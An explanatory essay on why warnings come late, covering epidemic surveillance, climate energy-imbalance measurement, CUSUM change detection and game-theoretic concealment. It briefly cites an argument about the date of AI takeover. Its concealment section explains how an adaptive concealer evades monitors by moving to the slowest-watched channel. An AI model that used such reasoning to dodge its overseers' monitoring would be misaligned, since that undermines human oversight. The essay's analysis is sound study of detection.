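# Why more monitoring shortens delays caused by inertia and noise but may not shorten delays caused by concealment

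## Three reasons why a danger is noticed late

A harmful process usually runs for a while before anyone has grounds to act against it. The usual remedy for late warnings is to add instruments, inspections and reports, but how well this works depends on why the warning came late. The effects of the danger may take time to appear (inertia), its signs may be faint or observers may take too few samples (noise), or someone may be hiding it (concealment). There is a simple argument that more monitoring reliably shortens delays due to inertia and noise but may not shorten delays due to concealment, because whoever is hiding the danger can adapt to the monitoring.

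### From onset to action

*Onset* is when the harmful process begins. The *detection lag* runs from onset until an observer has good reason to raise an alarm, and the *response lag* runs from the alarm until action takes effect. A *disclosure lag* runs from when somebody privately discovers the harm until they tell the people affected, or the public. Disclosure and response can overlap, since a ministry can close a well before it explains why, or announce a problem and then do nothing.

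These definitions only work if the observer is fixed. If a food company knows that its product is contaminated but does not tell the inspector, the delay after the company's laboratory result is a disclosure lag for the company and part of the detection lag for the inspector. Public health researchers record these dates separately for this reason. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, for example, has separate dates for the start of an outbreak, its discovery and the first public communication about it.

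The date an outbreak began often depends on a convention. In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) dated 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. They counted from the first symptoms of the first known case if a disease was new to a place, and from the day cases rose a preset amount above the usual level if it was always present there. The median event was first recorded after 6 days (range 0 to 157). Health authorities typically heard of it the same day, and the early response took another 8 days. The countries chose the events themselves and needed usable records for them, so these figures may understate typical delays. An event may also be recorded some days before there is good reason to raise an alarm.

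The 7-1-7 target allows 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 to notify the authorities and 7 to complete the early response. Thailand applied it to 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that, among events with the necessary dates, 85% met the target for detection, 73% for notification and 83% for response. Only half met all three, about what one would expect if each step failed independently (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 is 0.52). Better sensors address the delay in detection, but a country can fix that delay and still be late to notify the authorities or respond.

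### What a lag costs when harm grows

If harm builds up at a steady rate, a 20-day lag adds 20 days' worth of harm. But if harm grows exponentially, doubling every *T* days, it increases by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) over a lag of *L* days. With a doubling time of 4 days, harm grows 2⁵ = 32-fold during a 20-day detection lag, and a response lag of 8 more days raises this to 128-fold. Halving the detection lag to 10 days reduces the 32-fold growth to about 6-fold, rather than 16-fold. The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time, which observers rarely know well at the start. If harm doubles every 3 days instead of 4, it grows about 100-fold over the same 20-day lag.

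Covid-19 in March 2020 was close to this textbook case. In *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020) estimated that cases in Europe doubled about every 3 days before social distancing slowed them, and that a measure typically took 9 days, or three doublings, to show a visible effect. In the UK, daily confirmed cases kept rising for 9 days after the first control measure and grew roughly eightfold. At that speed, they pointed out, doubling a region's hospital capacity gives it 3 more days before its hospitals are full.

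To prevent a catastrophe, the lag in noticing the danger must end before the *point of no return*, the moment after which no available response will work. This moment can come long before the catastrophe. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* argues that the date that matters for artificial intelligence is when people lose the ability to change the outcome much, which could be years before any AI system visibly holds power. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making a similar point about climate change, whose effects arrive late. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose influence gradually over several years, in which case a single date is only an approximation.

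Suppose a harm keeps doubling and is beyond control once it reaches 1,024 times its initial size, which takes 10 doublings. If each doubling takes 4 days, the harm reaches that size in 40 days, and a detection lag of 20 days leaves 20 for the response. If each takes 2 days, it reaches that size in 20 days, and the same lag leaves no time to respond.

### Inertia, noise and concealment

The *inertial lag* is the part of the detection lag that comes from a physical or biological delay between a cause and its observed effect. For example, the ocean warms slowly, so some of the warming from today's emissions will show up only decades from now. The *noisy lag* comes from weak signals, random variation or sparse measurement. An epidemic can spread unnoticed through a city that runs few tests, because the early cases look like ordinary winter illnesses.

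The *concealment lag* is the part of the delay caused by an agent that shapes what the monitor sees to avoid an alarm. A bank hiding its losses is the standard example. FDIC OIG's *Former President and CEO of Failed Oklahoma Bank Pleads Guilty*, a notice from the inspector general of the US deposit insurer, reports that Danny Seibel of the First National Bank of Lindsay used new loans and the bank's own money to cover loans that friends and neighbours had not repaid. His plea, as quoted by the trade news site Banking Dive, dates the scheme from about March 2020 to September 2024. The OCC (2024), the regulator of national banks, then appointed a receiver after identifying "false and deceptive bank records". The OCC had examined the bank in the five years before it failed, and Treasury OIG's *Failed Bank Limited Review Memorandum First National Bank of Lindsay* (2025) drew on those examination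 reports.

Some of those four and a half years may not be concealment lag. A loan takes time to go bad, which is inertia, and examiners generally read a sample of the files, which is sparse measurement. Most real cases are mixed like this. In the British epidemic, as Pellis and colleagues describe it, people with symptoms were tested only if they later needed hospital care. The delay before a case was counted therefore included the incubation period (inertia), the wait between first symptoms and hospital (largely a choice about whom to test) and the wait for a result.

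More monitoring may not shorten delays caused by concealment, because a source that knows of the monitor can change the signal. Seawater warms at the same rate whether or not there is a thermometer in it, so more measurements can shorten the delays caused by inertia and noise. American Banker's *Former CEO of failed Okla. bank indicted on fraud charges* reports the allegation that Seibel altered the packets he prepared for the bank's board and loan committee. If so, the contents of the packets depended on who was going to read them.

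The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the same distinction in the 1950s, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, by describing two devils. The Augustinian devil is mere disorder, which may take all our resources to understand but does not change its behaviour to confuse us again. The Manichaean devil is an opponent who bluffs and who changes policy at the first sign that we are discovering it. Wiener considered nature Augustinian. A physicist can therefore succeed through his good days despite many bad ones, while a chess player's success depends on his worst moments, because an alert opponent will exploit them.

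The difference affects how a limited budget should be spent. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved a model in which a defender divides a fixed resource among sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the resource on priority sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread it so as to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable site. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object on similar grounds to applying engineering methods to terrorism, because terrorists, unlike failing equipment, research their options before deciding what to do.

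The test applies separately to each link between the harm and the observer, because the links can differ. For example, a governor who dislikes a case count may react to it even though the virus does not. The word "knew" is also not meant too literally. Barnyard grass in rice paddies has come to resemble rice because for centuries farmers pulled up the plants that did not look like it. So a process with no agent behind it can adapt to a monitor if the monitor's owner removes whatever is detected and the remainder reproduces. In what follows, a *concealer* is an agent that chooses its behaviour partly based on how others monitor it, and the weeds are a borderline case.

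### What "more monitoring" can mean

More monitoring can mean adding copies of an existing sensor or taking readings more often. Adding copies averages out errors that are independent from copy to copy, but does not reduce an error that all the copies share. A change can go unnoticed for up to seven days with weekly readings and up to one day with daily readings, so more frequent readings help when the gap between them is a large part of the lag.

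Measuring a different quantity is a bigger change than adding more sensors of the same kind, and it often does more to shorten delays caused by inertia. An instrument that measures carbon dioxide in the air can detect the cause of warming before the sea warms, which extra thermometers cannot do.

Better analysis adds no data, and its value is easy to underrate. When Bochner and colleagues asked officials what had delayed detection, the most common answer was that health workers were not aware of the disease or did not suspect it. This accounted for 12 of 41 bottlenecks, compared with 4 for delays in laboratory confirmation. When health workers miss a disease in this way, the patient may already be in front of them.

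### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument goes as follows.

1. Inertial and noisy processes do not react to measurement.
2. So added informative measurement cannot lengthen the delay in noticing them, and it usually shortens it.
3. A concealer chooses what it emits in view of the monitor.
4. A concealer often has an affordable alternative, some other way of doing the same thing that the monitor sees less well.

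Therefore, added monitoring may leave a concealer's detection lag unchanged.

Premise 1, Wiener's observation about nature, holds for oceans and for most epidemics over the weeks that matter. Premise 2 rests on a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) explains it in terms of *garbling*. Instrument B is a garbling of instrument A if B's readings could be reproduced by adding noise to A's. Blackwell showed, for finite problems, that B is a garbling of A if and only if, in every decision, the lowest expected loss a lone decision-maker can achieve with A is no higher than with B. An observer who adds a sensor can always ignore the new readings, so the best result achievable with the old and new readings together cannot be worse than with the old ones alone.

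To draw a conclusion about delay from this, we have to hold fixed the *false-alarm budget*, which is how often the observer will tolerate an alarm when nothing has happened. Otherwise the observer might reasonably use the new information to reduce false alarms and wait longer than before. With the budget fixed, the observer can still use the old alarm rule, so the best rule is at least as fast on average as the old one.

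The word "informative" in premise 2 matters too, because the theorem assumes that ignoring data takes no time or effort. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* reports that South Sudan's health system received 414,057 alerts after August 2023. Staff verified 7% of them and confirmed nine outbreaks, or one for about every 46,000 alerts. Somebody had to decide which alerts to follow up, and extra alerts of that quality could easily delay a small office, though these figures don't prove that the number of alerts slowed detection in South Sudan.

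Under premises 3 and 4, Blackwell's theorem no longer guarantees that more information does no harm. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) explain in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that when there is another player, everyone reacts to a change in who can see what, so a player can lose by seeing more. Their example is two manufacturers choosing how much to produce. Suppose, for illustration, that the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If neither firm sees the other's choice, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm watches the other choose first, the leader makes 6, and the follower's best reply is to make 3 and earn 9. The follower would do better if it could credibly promise to ignore what it sees, but it can't, and the leader knows that.

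*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) gives the clearest example of why the opponent's alternative matters. In one of its games, a player can buy information about an opponent who has a safe strategy available. When the information is too cheap, the opponent uses the safe strategy so often that the player is worse off than if no information were for sale. This is an imperfect model of concealment, because customs succeeds when a smuggler switches to honest trade. The result applies to concealment only when the safe strategy is another way to cause the same harm.

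Suppose an activity can proceed and leave traces through three routes, or *channels*, on which monitors would raise an alarm after 5, 12 and 30 days. A process that leaves traces on all three is noticed on day 5, the minimum. A concealer that can use any channel, and can keep to one, chooses the slowest and has 30 days, the maximum. If the fastest monitor's delay falls from 5 days to 2, the first process is noticed on day 2, but the concealer still has 30 days. If the slowest monitor's delay falls from 30 days to 10 instead, the concealer moves to the 12-day channel and has only 12 days.

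More monitoring may not shorten delays caused by concealment, because its effect depends on where it is added and what else the concealer has the means to do. Theory does not support a more pessimistic conclusion. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who gets it, although it can fail to help. Real contests are seldom zero-sum, since a smuggler, for example, wants income rather than harm for its own sake, and in these contests a new monitor can help or hurt. The argument could fail in particular cases where hiding demands more than the concealer can manage, where monitors are independent enough that fooling one does not fool the others, or where the concealer never expected some of the sensors.

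## Delay from inertia: measuring the cause before the effect arrives

Global warming has an inertial lag because the ocean warms slowly, so today's temperature understates the effect of the gases already in the air. But observers can measure another quantity decades earlier, and a one-line model shows why.

### The energy balance

Treat the planet as a single box of water that heats up when more energy comes in than goes out:

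*C* d*T*/d*t* = *F* − *λT*

Here *T* is the warming since pre-industrial times, in kelvin (one kelvin of warming equals one degree Celsius). The *forcing*, *F*, is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other outside influences, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. A warmer planet radiates more heat to space, and *λ* is how much more, in watts per square metre for each kelvin of warming, after clouds, water vapour and ice have adjusted. *C* is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the box by one kelvin, and the delay exists because *C* is large.

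The right-hand side is the *energy imbalance*, *N* = *F* − *λT*, and the box warms while *N* is positive. If the forcing stays constant, warming stops when *λT* equals *F*, at *T* = *F*/*λ*. The remaining warming is therefore *F*/*λ* − *T*, which equals *N*/*λ*.

Suppose that *F* is 3 W/m², *λ* is 1.2 W/m² per kelvin, and the planet has warmed by 1.5 K. The warming sends an extra 1.8 W/m² to space, which leaves an imbalance of 1.2 W/m². Dividing by *λ* gives 1.0 K still to come, for a total of 2.5 K. An observer can measure the imbalance now, but the remaining warming arrives slowly. In this model, about 63% of it arrives within a time *C*/*λ*, which equals the remaining warming divided by the current rate of warming. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the current rate of human-induced warming at 0.27 K per decade, so *C*/*λ* would be about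 37 years. This is a rough guide, because the ocean's surface layer responds within years while its depths take centuries.

The equation also implies that the imbalance peaks before the temperature does, because temperature stops rising only when *N* has fallen to zero. *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* (Mauritsen, Tsushima and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a simulation of emissions cuts strong enough to keep warming below 2 °C, where the imbalance peaks decades before the temperature. A government could therefore check, long before the warming stopped, whether its cuts were working. It would also see bad surprises early, for example if air pollution had been hiding more warming than scientists thought.

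### Constant forcing and zero emissions

*N*/*λ* is the further warming that would occur if the forcing stayed constant. People often describe it as warming already "in the pipeline", which wrongly suggests that it would arrive even if all emissions stopped. Keeping carbon dioxide at today's concentration would require further emissions, because the ocean and land keep removing some of it from the air. If emissions stopped, the concentration would fall and the forcing would fall with it. In the example above, a drop in *F* from 3.0 to 1.8 W/m² would bring the imbalance to zero and leave the temperature at 1.5 K.

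Climate scientists call the further warming from past carbon dioxide emissions the *zero emissions commitment*. Forster and colleagues in effect treat it as about zero when they estimate the carbon budget, which is how much carbon dioxide people can still emit. For the 1.5 °C budget, they start from 1.24 °C of warming averaged over 2016–2025, allow 0.10 °C for other pollutants, and convert the remaining 0.16 °C into about 360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with nothing set aside for delayed warming. They also report that some of the budgets turn negative when they include the uncertainty in this commitment along with other uncertainties and require a high chance of staying under a low limit. A negative budget means that past emissions have already committed the world to crossing the limit.

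Sulphate particles from burning fuel reflect sunlight and fall out of the air within weeks, while carbon dioxide stays for centuries. By 2025, greenhouse gases alone had caused more than 1.6 °C of warming, on the central estimate, but cooling from other human influences, mainly these particles, had offset part of it. A sudden end to all emissions would quickly remove most of that cooling.

### Floats and satellites

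Scientists measure the imbalance in two main ways. The first is to measure how fast the ocean gains heat, which gives most of *N* because about 90% of the surplus heat goes into the ocean. Thousands of autonomous floats, known as Argo, record the ocean's temperature at different depths. The second is to measure radiation from space. NASA's CERES instruments, carried on satellites, measure the sunlight the Earth reflects and the infrared radiation it emits, while an instrument on the International Space Station measures the incoming sunlight.

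The imbalance is a difference of about 1 W/m² between incoming and outgoing flows of roughly 340 W/m² each, so a calibration error of half a percent would be larger than the imbalance itself. Mauritsen and colleagues explain that scientists therefore set the satellite record's average level for July 2005 to June 2015 using estimates, mostly from the floats, of the heat the Earth had stored. So the satellites provide a separate check on how the imbalance changes, but not on its average level.

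Forster and colleagues estimate an average imbalance of 1.04 W/m² for 2006–2025, with a range of 0.82 to 1.25. Their estimate for 1976–1995 is 0.40, with a range of −0.03 to 0.84. The earlier range includes zero, so even in hindsight the ocean data from those years are barely precise enough to establish that the planet was gaining heat.

The imbalance is clearly growing. *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026), from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, reports that the imbalance is the highest in a 65-year record. From 2001 to 2025 it rose by 0.30 ± 0.1 W/m² per decade according to ocean data and by 0.44 ± 0.13 according to satellites, which agree within their uncertainties. *Top-of-atmosphere radiation over the last millennium reconstructed from proxies* (2025) finds that the recent satellite trend is far larger than natural variation before industrialisation, which it reconstructs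 from indirect climate records.

Over short periods the two methods agree less well. *Locally stationary Argo ocean heat content estimates* (2026) finds a statistically significant drop in the ocean's heat uptake in 2015–16 that does not appear in the satellite data. The differences start to shrink only when the researchers average over 36 months. Confirming a change with both methods may therefore take about three years, still much less than the decades the temperature can take to respond.

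### How far upstream to measure

Carbon dioxide comes earlier in the causal chain than the imbalance, but measuring it alone is not enough to predict future warming, because that also requires a model of everything else that matters, including particles and clouds. Scientists know the concentration of carbon dioxide in 2025 to about one part in a thousand (425.6 ± 0.4 parts per million). Forster and colleagues' estimate of the total human forcing in 2025 is far less precise, at 3.10 W/m² with a range of 2.35 to 3.83.

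Measuring only the expected cause is risky, as 2023 showed. The imbalance reached 1.8 W/m² that year, twice what climate models predicted, according to Mauritsen and colleagues. It began to fall in the second half of the year, and El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, probably explains part of the spike. But they argue that the longer rise exceeds what natural variation in the models can explain. The main change seems to be that the Earth reflects less sunlight, for reasons scientists don't yet understand well. Carbon dioxide measurements alone would not have revealed this, but the imbalance includes the effects of all causes, even those nobody thought to look for.

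Even a good measurement of the imbalance does not give a precise forecast, because *λ* is uncertain. As a crude illustration, recent estimates put forcing at 3.10 W/m², the imbalance at 1.12 W/m² (the average for 2013–2025) and human-induced warming at 1.37 K. With these values, the one-box equation gives a *λ* of about 1.4 W/m² per kelvin and about 0.8 K of warming still to come at constant forcing. The low end of the forcing range gives about 1.2 K, and the high end about 0.6 K. So the imbalance is early and fairly strong evidence that more warming is coming if forcing stays where it is, but much weaker evidence of how much.

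### From infection to death

Epidemics have the same structure on a scale of days. An infection leads to symptoms, then in some people to hospital admission, and in some of those to death. Each step takes time, and observers can count people at any of them. Pellis and colleagues estimated that in early 2020, Covid-19 symptoms began an average of about 5 days after infection. *Understanding an evolving pandemic* (Ward and Johnsen, 2021) used British patient records to estimate the later delays in four periods up to January 2021. Across those periods, the estimated average time was 8.0 to 9.7 days from infection to hospital admission, 10.3 to 15.0 days from admission to death, and 17.4 to 24.7 days from infection to death.

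In the first wave, the average time from infection was 8.0 days to hospital admission and 19.6 days to death. Counting admissions instead of deaths gains less than the nearly 12 days between these averages when the epidemic is growing fast. When infections double every 3 days, recent infections greatly outnumber older ones, so an unusually large share of each day's deaths are among people who died soon after infection. With that doubling time and the spread of delays that Ward and Johnsen fitted, deaths trail infections by about 13 days, and admissions trail them by about 6 or 7. Counting admissions therefore gives warning about 6 days, or two doublings, earlier, when the epidemic is a quarter of the size it would reach by the time deaths gave the same warning.

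Sewage samples can reveal infections before anybody seeks a test, because many infected people shed the virus's genetic material in their faeces whether or not they have symptoms. *Evaluation of wastewater SARS-CoV-2 surveillance for monitoring COVID-19 trends and early warning* (Ohlson, Rehn and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies from early in the pandemic found that trends in wastewater ran about a week ahead of reported cases. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* (2025) found that peaks in wastewater came an average of 5.2 days before peaks in cases.

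This lead can change. *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*, a review, describes measurements from two Canadian cities where wastewater's lead over hospital admissions fell from 10–14 days before mass vaccination to 3–4 days afterwards. Wastewater's correlation with admissions was stronger in the later period, so it had not become a worse guide to the epidemic. The time gained from an upstream measurement depends on how far the downstream one lags behind it.

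Wastewater sampling sometimes gives no earlier warning than case counts. Ohlson and colleagues compared weekly samples from 19 Swedish treatment plants with reported cases between July 2023 and December 2024. During a seven-week rise in cases, the national correlation between wastewater and cases was 0.99 in the same week but only 0.64 with cases a week later. They found no consistent early warning, although weekly data could easily miss a lead of two or three days. *Wastewater Respiratory Virus Surveillance in Remote Community, Alaska, USA, 2022–2024* reports a peak in wastewater 8 days after the peak in clinical cases.

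An early signal can also be hard to read. *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway* (2023) describes how, in autumn 2022, wastewater measurements pointed to a new wave while the national weekly report still called the spread flat or stable. But the measurements often fluctuated from week to week, and officials couldn't tell at the time which increases were real.

### Placement, commitment and response

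More monitoring therefore shortens delays from inertia mainly when it measures something closer to the cause. Premise 1 of the argument holds here, because no term in the energy balance depends on who is measuring. But adding more surface thermometers would only reduce the error in *T*, which is a problem of noise, and *T* would still lag behind its cause by decades.

Thermometers can also be used to measure how fast the ocean is gaining heat if they take readings at many depths. Argo floats do this, and scientists add up the readings. Forster, Rosen and colleagues (2026) note in *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* that temperature readings deep enough to measure the imbalance accurately have existed for only a few decades.

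Observers can also lose this advantage. Four sets of CERES instruments are in orbit, and all are due for retirement. NASA plans to launch a successor, Libera, in 2027, and Mauritsen and colleagues expect it to be the only such instrument in space within a decade. Successive instruments have to overlap so that scientists can calibrate one against another, and a gap would break the record. An extra satellite would therefore be very valuable even though it would take the same measurements.

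Better-placed monitoring still does not change the effects that are already on the way when the alarm sounds. *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures* modelled an intervention that immediately stopped all new infections. The number of people with severe infections still peaked about 9 days later, and the number with critical infections about 15 days later, because those patients had caught the virus before the intervention. With a more realistic intervention, 70% effective, the delays were about 17 and 30 days. An earlier alarm can reduce these effects, but only if people act on it while fewer are infected.

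The response lag is a separate problem, and for climate change it is now the much larger one. Global greenhouse gas emissions reached the equivalent of 56.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, decades after scientists first warned of climate change. Forster and colleagues estimate that from the start of 2026 the world could emit another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C of warming. At the 2025 rate, that would take a little more than three years.

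## Delay from noise and sparse measurement: how much more sensors help

Noise delays detection because one reading is rarely enough to tell whether anything has changed. Statisticians study this problem as *sequential change detection*. Readings arrive one at a time, their distribution shifts at an unknown moment, and the observer decides after each reading whether to raise an alarm. The theory gives the shortest possible delay for a given limit on false alarms, so it also shows how much an extra sensor can help.

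### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a gauge gives one reading a day. On ordinary days the readings follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After the harmful process begins, the curve shifts to center on 0.5. This makes a reading of 1.5 more likely, but such a reading is still too common on ordinary days to justify an alarm.

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever a single reading exceeds a cut-off. If the observer will tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the cut-off has to be about 3.1. After the change, readings exceed this only about once in 210 days, so the average delay is about seven months.

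This rule wastes evidence because it ignores all earlier readings. The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines it as follows.

1. For each reading *x*, divide its probability density after the change by its density before the change, and take the natural logarithm. In the example this *log-likelihood ratio* is 0.5*x* − 0.125.
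2. Add the result to the running total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, *b*.

If the first three readings are 0.3, 1.2 and −0.9, the total rises to 0.025, then to 0.5, and then resets to zero. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, which the evidence of a real change would first have to cancel.

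Apart from the resets, each reading lowers the sum by 0.125 on average before the change and raises it by the same amount afterward. The average gain after the change is the *evidence rate*, *D*, which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For bell curves of equal width, *D* is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, so halving the shift reduces *D* to a quarter.

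A low threshold gives quicker alarms but more false ones. Xie and colleagues simulated a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500, too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 readings after the shift. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at reading 112. The 60-reading delay was short by luck, since the average delay in this set-up, starting from a total of zero, is about 250 readings.

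### Lorden's bound

Let *γ* be the average number of readings between false alarms when nothing has changed. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, credits him with the first theory of the best worst-case delay, in 1971. He showed that when *γ* is large, no rule can have a worst-case average delay much shorter than

ln *γ* / *D*

readings, and that CUSUM achieves this. The worst case here covers both when the change happens and what the readings before it happened to be.

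If nothing has changed, the probability that the evidence counted from any given day ever reaches *b* by chance is at most *e*^(−*b*). A chance run can start on any day, so false alarms are at least about *e*^*b* readings apart on average. Setting *b* to ln *γ* therefore keeps the observer within the false-alarm budget. After a real change, the total rises by *D* per reading, so it takes about ln *γ* / *D* readings to reach *b*.

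In the example, *γ* is 1,000, its logarithm is 6.9, and *D* is 0.125, which gives an approximate delay of 55 readings. This approximation is too high when *γ* is this small. A threshold of 6.9 would produce a false alarm only about once in 14,000 readings, so the observer can lower it until false alarms come about once in 1,000. A more exact calculation then gives CUSUM an average delay of about 31 readings. The simple rule took 210 readings with the same gauge, so better analysis alone has removed most of the delay.

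The formula is more useful for showing what the delay depends on. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln 10 / *D*, or about 18 readings, to the delay, whether *γ* starts at 1,000 or a million. Doubling the evidence rate halves the delay.

### Several sensors

If the sensors' errors are independent, their evidence rates add. *Distributed Bayesian Quickest Change Detection in Sensor Networks* (Li, Kar and colleagues, 2015) derives this for a network that pools its readings. Four gauges like the one above have a combined *D* of 0.5, and the formula gives a delay of about 14 days instead of 55. The more exact calculation gives between 10 and 11 days instead of 31, a threefold improvement rather than a fourfold one.

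This assumes that the change reaches every sensor at once. *Quickest Change Detection of a Markov Process Across a Sensor Array* (Raghavan and Veeravalli, 2008) models a change that passes along a line of sensors, as a pollutant might drift downstream. Its simulations indicated that when the change moves slowly, some sensors might contribute nothing at practical false-alarm rates. The first few could supply enough evidence for an alarm before the change reached the rest.

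Sensors that never register the change can lengthen the delay if the observer handles them carelessly. *Multi-Sensor Sequential Change Detection with Unknown Change Propagation Pattern* (2017) notes that such sensors add noise to the decision, and describes methods that count only sensors whose own evidence exceeds a local threshold. If only one gauge out of ten registers the change and the observer averages all ten, the evidence rate falls to a tenth of what that one gauge provides, and the delay rises from 55 days to about 550. If the observer instead runs a separate CUSUM on each gauge, with *γ* raised to 10,000 to allow for the ten gauges, the delay is about 74 days. Not knowing which gauge to watch therefore adds about 19 days.

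An observer may know neither which sensors a change will affect nor what their readings will look like afterward. Sargun and Koksal (2020), in *Quickest Detection over Sensor Networks with Unknown Post-Change Distribution*, designed a rule for this case. Its delay still grows only with the logarithm of *γ*, although it can be longer than the best possible delay by a constant factor.

### Correlated noise

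Sensors near each other often make the same errors. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) gives the example of temperature or humidity sensors in the same area. If *n* sensors all register the same shift, and the noise in any two of them has correlation *ρ*, the combined evidence rate is

*nD* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With no correlation this is *nD*, as before. With a correlation of 0.3, four gauges provide only 2.1 times the evidence of one, and the delay is about 26 days instead of the 14 days with independent gauges. Adding more gauges with the same correlation cannot raise the evidence rate above *D*/*ρ*, which is 3.3 times the rate of a single gauge, so even a thousand of them would take longer to detect the change than four independent gauges.

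Correlated noise can also help if one of the sensors is unaffected by the change. For example, a second gauge upstream of a suspected leak might have noise that has a correlation of 0.9 with that of the downstream gauge. The observer can use the upstream readings to subtract most of the shared noise, which raises the evidence rate by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5. Although the upstream gauge can never detect the leak by itself, adding it raises the evidence rate more than adding three independent gauges that can.

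The same problem limits how much an observer gains from reading one sensor more often. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes how the statistician T. L. Lai extended Lorden's result to readings that depend on earlier ones. The delay is still ln *γ* divided by an evidence rate, but each reading adds only the evidence that earlier readings did not provide. If the noise on one day has a correlation of 0.5 with the noise on the day before, and this correlation fades steadily with time, each daily reading supplies a third of the evidence an independent one would. Taking two readings a day instead of one then raises the evidence per day by only about 3%, although it still shortens the wait for the next reading.

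### When the signal grows

So far the shift has stayed the same size, but an outbreak grows, and this changes what extra sensors are worth.

Suppose health officials raise the alarm once they have found five cases of a new disease. If they find 1% of all cases, the outbreak has to reach about 500 cases before they raise the alarm. If they find 10%, it has to reach only about 50. An outbreak that starts from one case and doubles every 4 days reaches 500 cases after about 36 days and 50 after about 23, so finding 10% of cases instead of 1% brings the alarm about 13 days earlier.

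In general, *k*-fold coverage saves log₂ *k* doubling times, so a tenfold increase saves 3.3. Raising coverage from 1% to 10% shortens the delay by 13 days, but shortening it by another 13 would require raising coverage from 10% to 100%, which means finding every case. More coverage therefore brings steeply diminishing returns in time. The returns in cases are much better, because each tenfold increase in coverage makes the outbreak ten times smaller at the alarm.

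This calculation assumes that every case the officials find is unmistakable. Often the cases are hidden among similar illnesses, and officials can only notice that the total is unusually high. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, analysed an exponentially growing signal in bell-curve noise. For a signal that starts at size *μ* and grows at rate *θ*, in noise with standard deviation *σ*, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

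(1 / 2*θ*) × ln(2*σ*² ln *γ* / *μ*²).

Averaging *k* independent sensors divides the noise variance *σ*² by *k*, which shortens the delay by ln *k* / (2*θ*), or half of log₂ *k* doubling times. Ten sensors therefore shorten the delay by about 1.7 doubling times, or 6.6 days if the outbreak doubles every 4 days. The factor of one half arises because averaging ten sensors reduces the noise by a factor of only √10, so the observer can notice the outbreak when it is only about 3.2 times smaller.

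In one of their simulated examples, adding sensors shortens the delay only slightly. The signal starts a thousand times smaller than the noise and grows by about 49% per reading. With *γ* at 1,000, the formula gives a delay of about 21 readings for one sensor and 18 for ten. With a constant signal, ten sensors would have cut the delay by a factor of ten. Because the signal here is growing, the evidence arrives mainly in the last few readings, however many sensors there are.

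A test specific to the new disease can therefore be more useful than extra sites that count fevers. It excludes fevers from other causes, so each later increase in coverage saves twice as much time as it would without the test.

Liang and colleagues also tested a version of their method on real Covid-19 case counts from New York City, Wayne County in Michigan and Hamilton County in Ohio. They estimated the normal level from 20 days of data and started monitoring on 15 June 2021, when cases were flat. The daily counts were erratic, but the statistic stayed near zero and then climbed almost vertically, passing the threshold around late July in all three places. This shows that the method can separate a new wave from the noise, although three examples are too few to establish how much time it saves.

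If the signal instead fades, as when a spill disperses, doubling the number of sensors can more than halve the delay. In one case that Liang and colleagues simulated, the shift shrinks in proportion to the elapsed time raised to the power −0.2. Their formula implies that doubling the sensors in that case divides the delay by about 3.2, because the observer collects the evidence while the signal is still strong. If a signal fades fast enough, one sensor may never collect the 6.9 units of evidence that the alarm requires. For example, a gauge that would gather only 3 units over the whole spill will probably miss it, but three such gauges would gather 9 units in total and probably detect it.

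### Sampling travellers and aircraft

Sampling at a few airports can cover people from many countries. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* modelled a network that tests wastewater from aircraft at 20 airports. These were the three busiest international airports in each of the World Health Organization's six regions, plus one more each in South America and Oceania. Choosing less busy airports generally delayed detection, because large hubs receive more flights from more places. Two networks with the same number of sites can therefore have quite different delays.

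Pooling many people in one sample increases coverage with fewer tests. *Wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 from aircraft to citywide monitoring* cites an earlier finding that testing aircraft wastewater was as effective as testing a random 20% of passengers. On a flight with 200 passengers, one wastewater sample would then be as effective as 40 swabs. By the formula for unmistakable cases, moving from swabbing 2% of passengers to this level of coverage would shorten the delay by 3.3 doublings.

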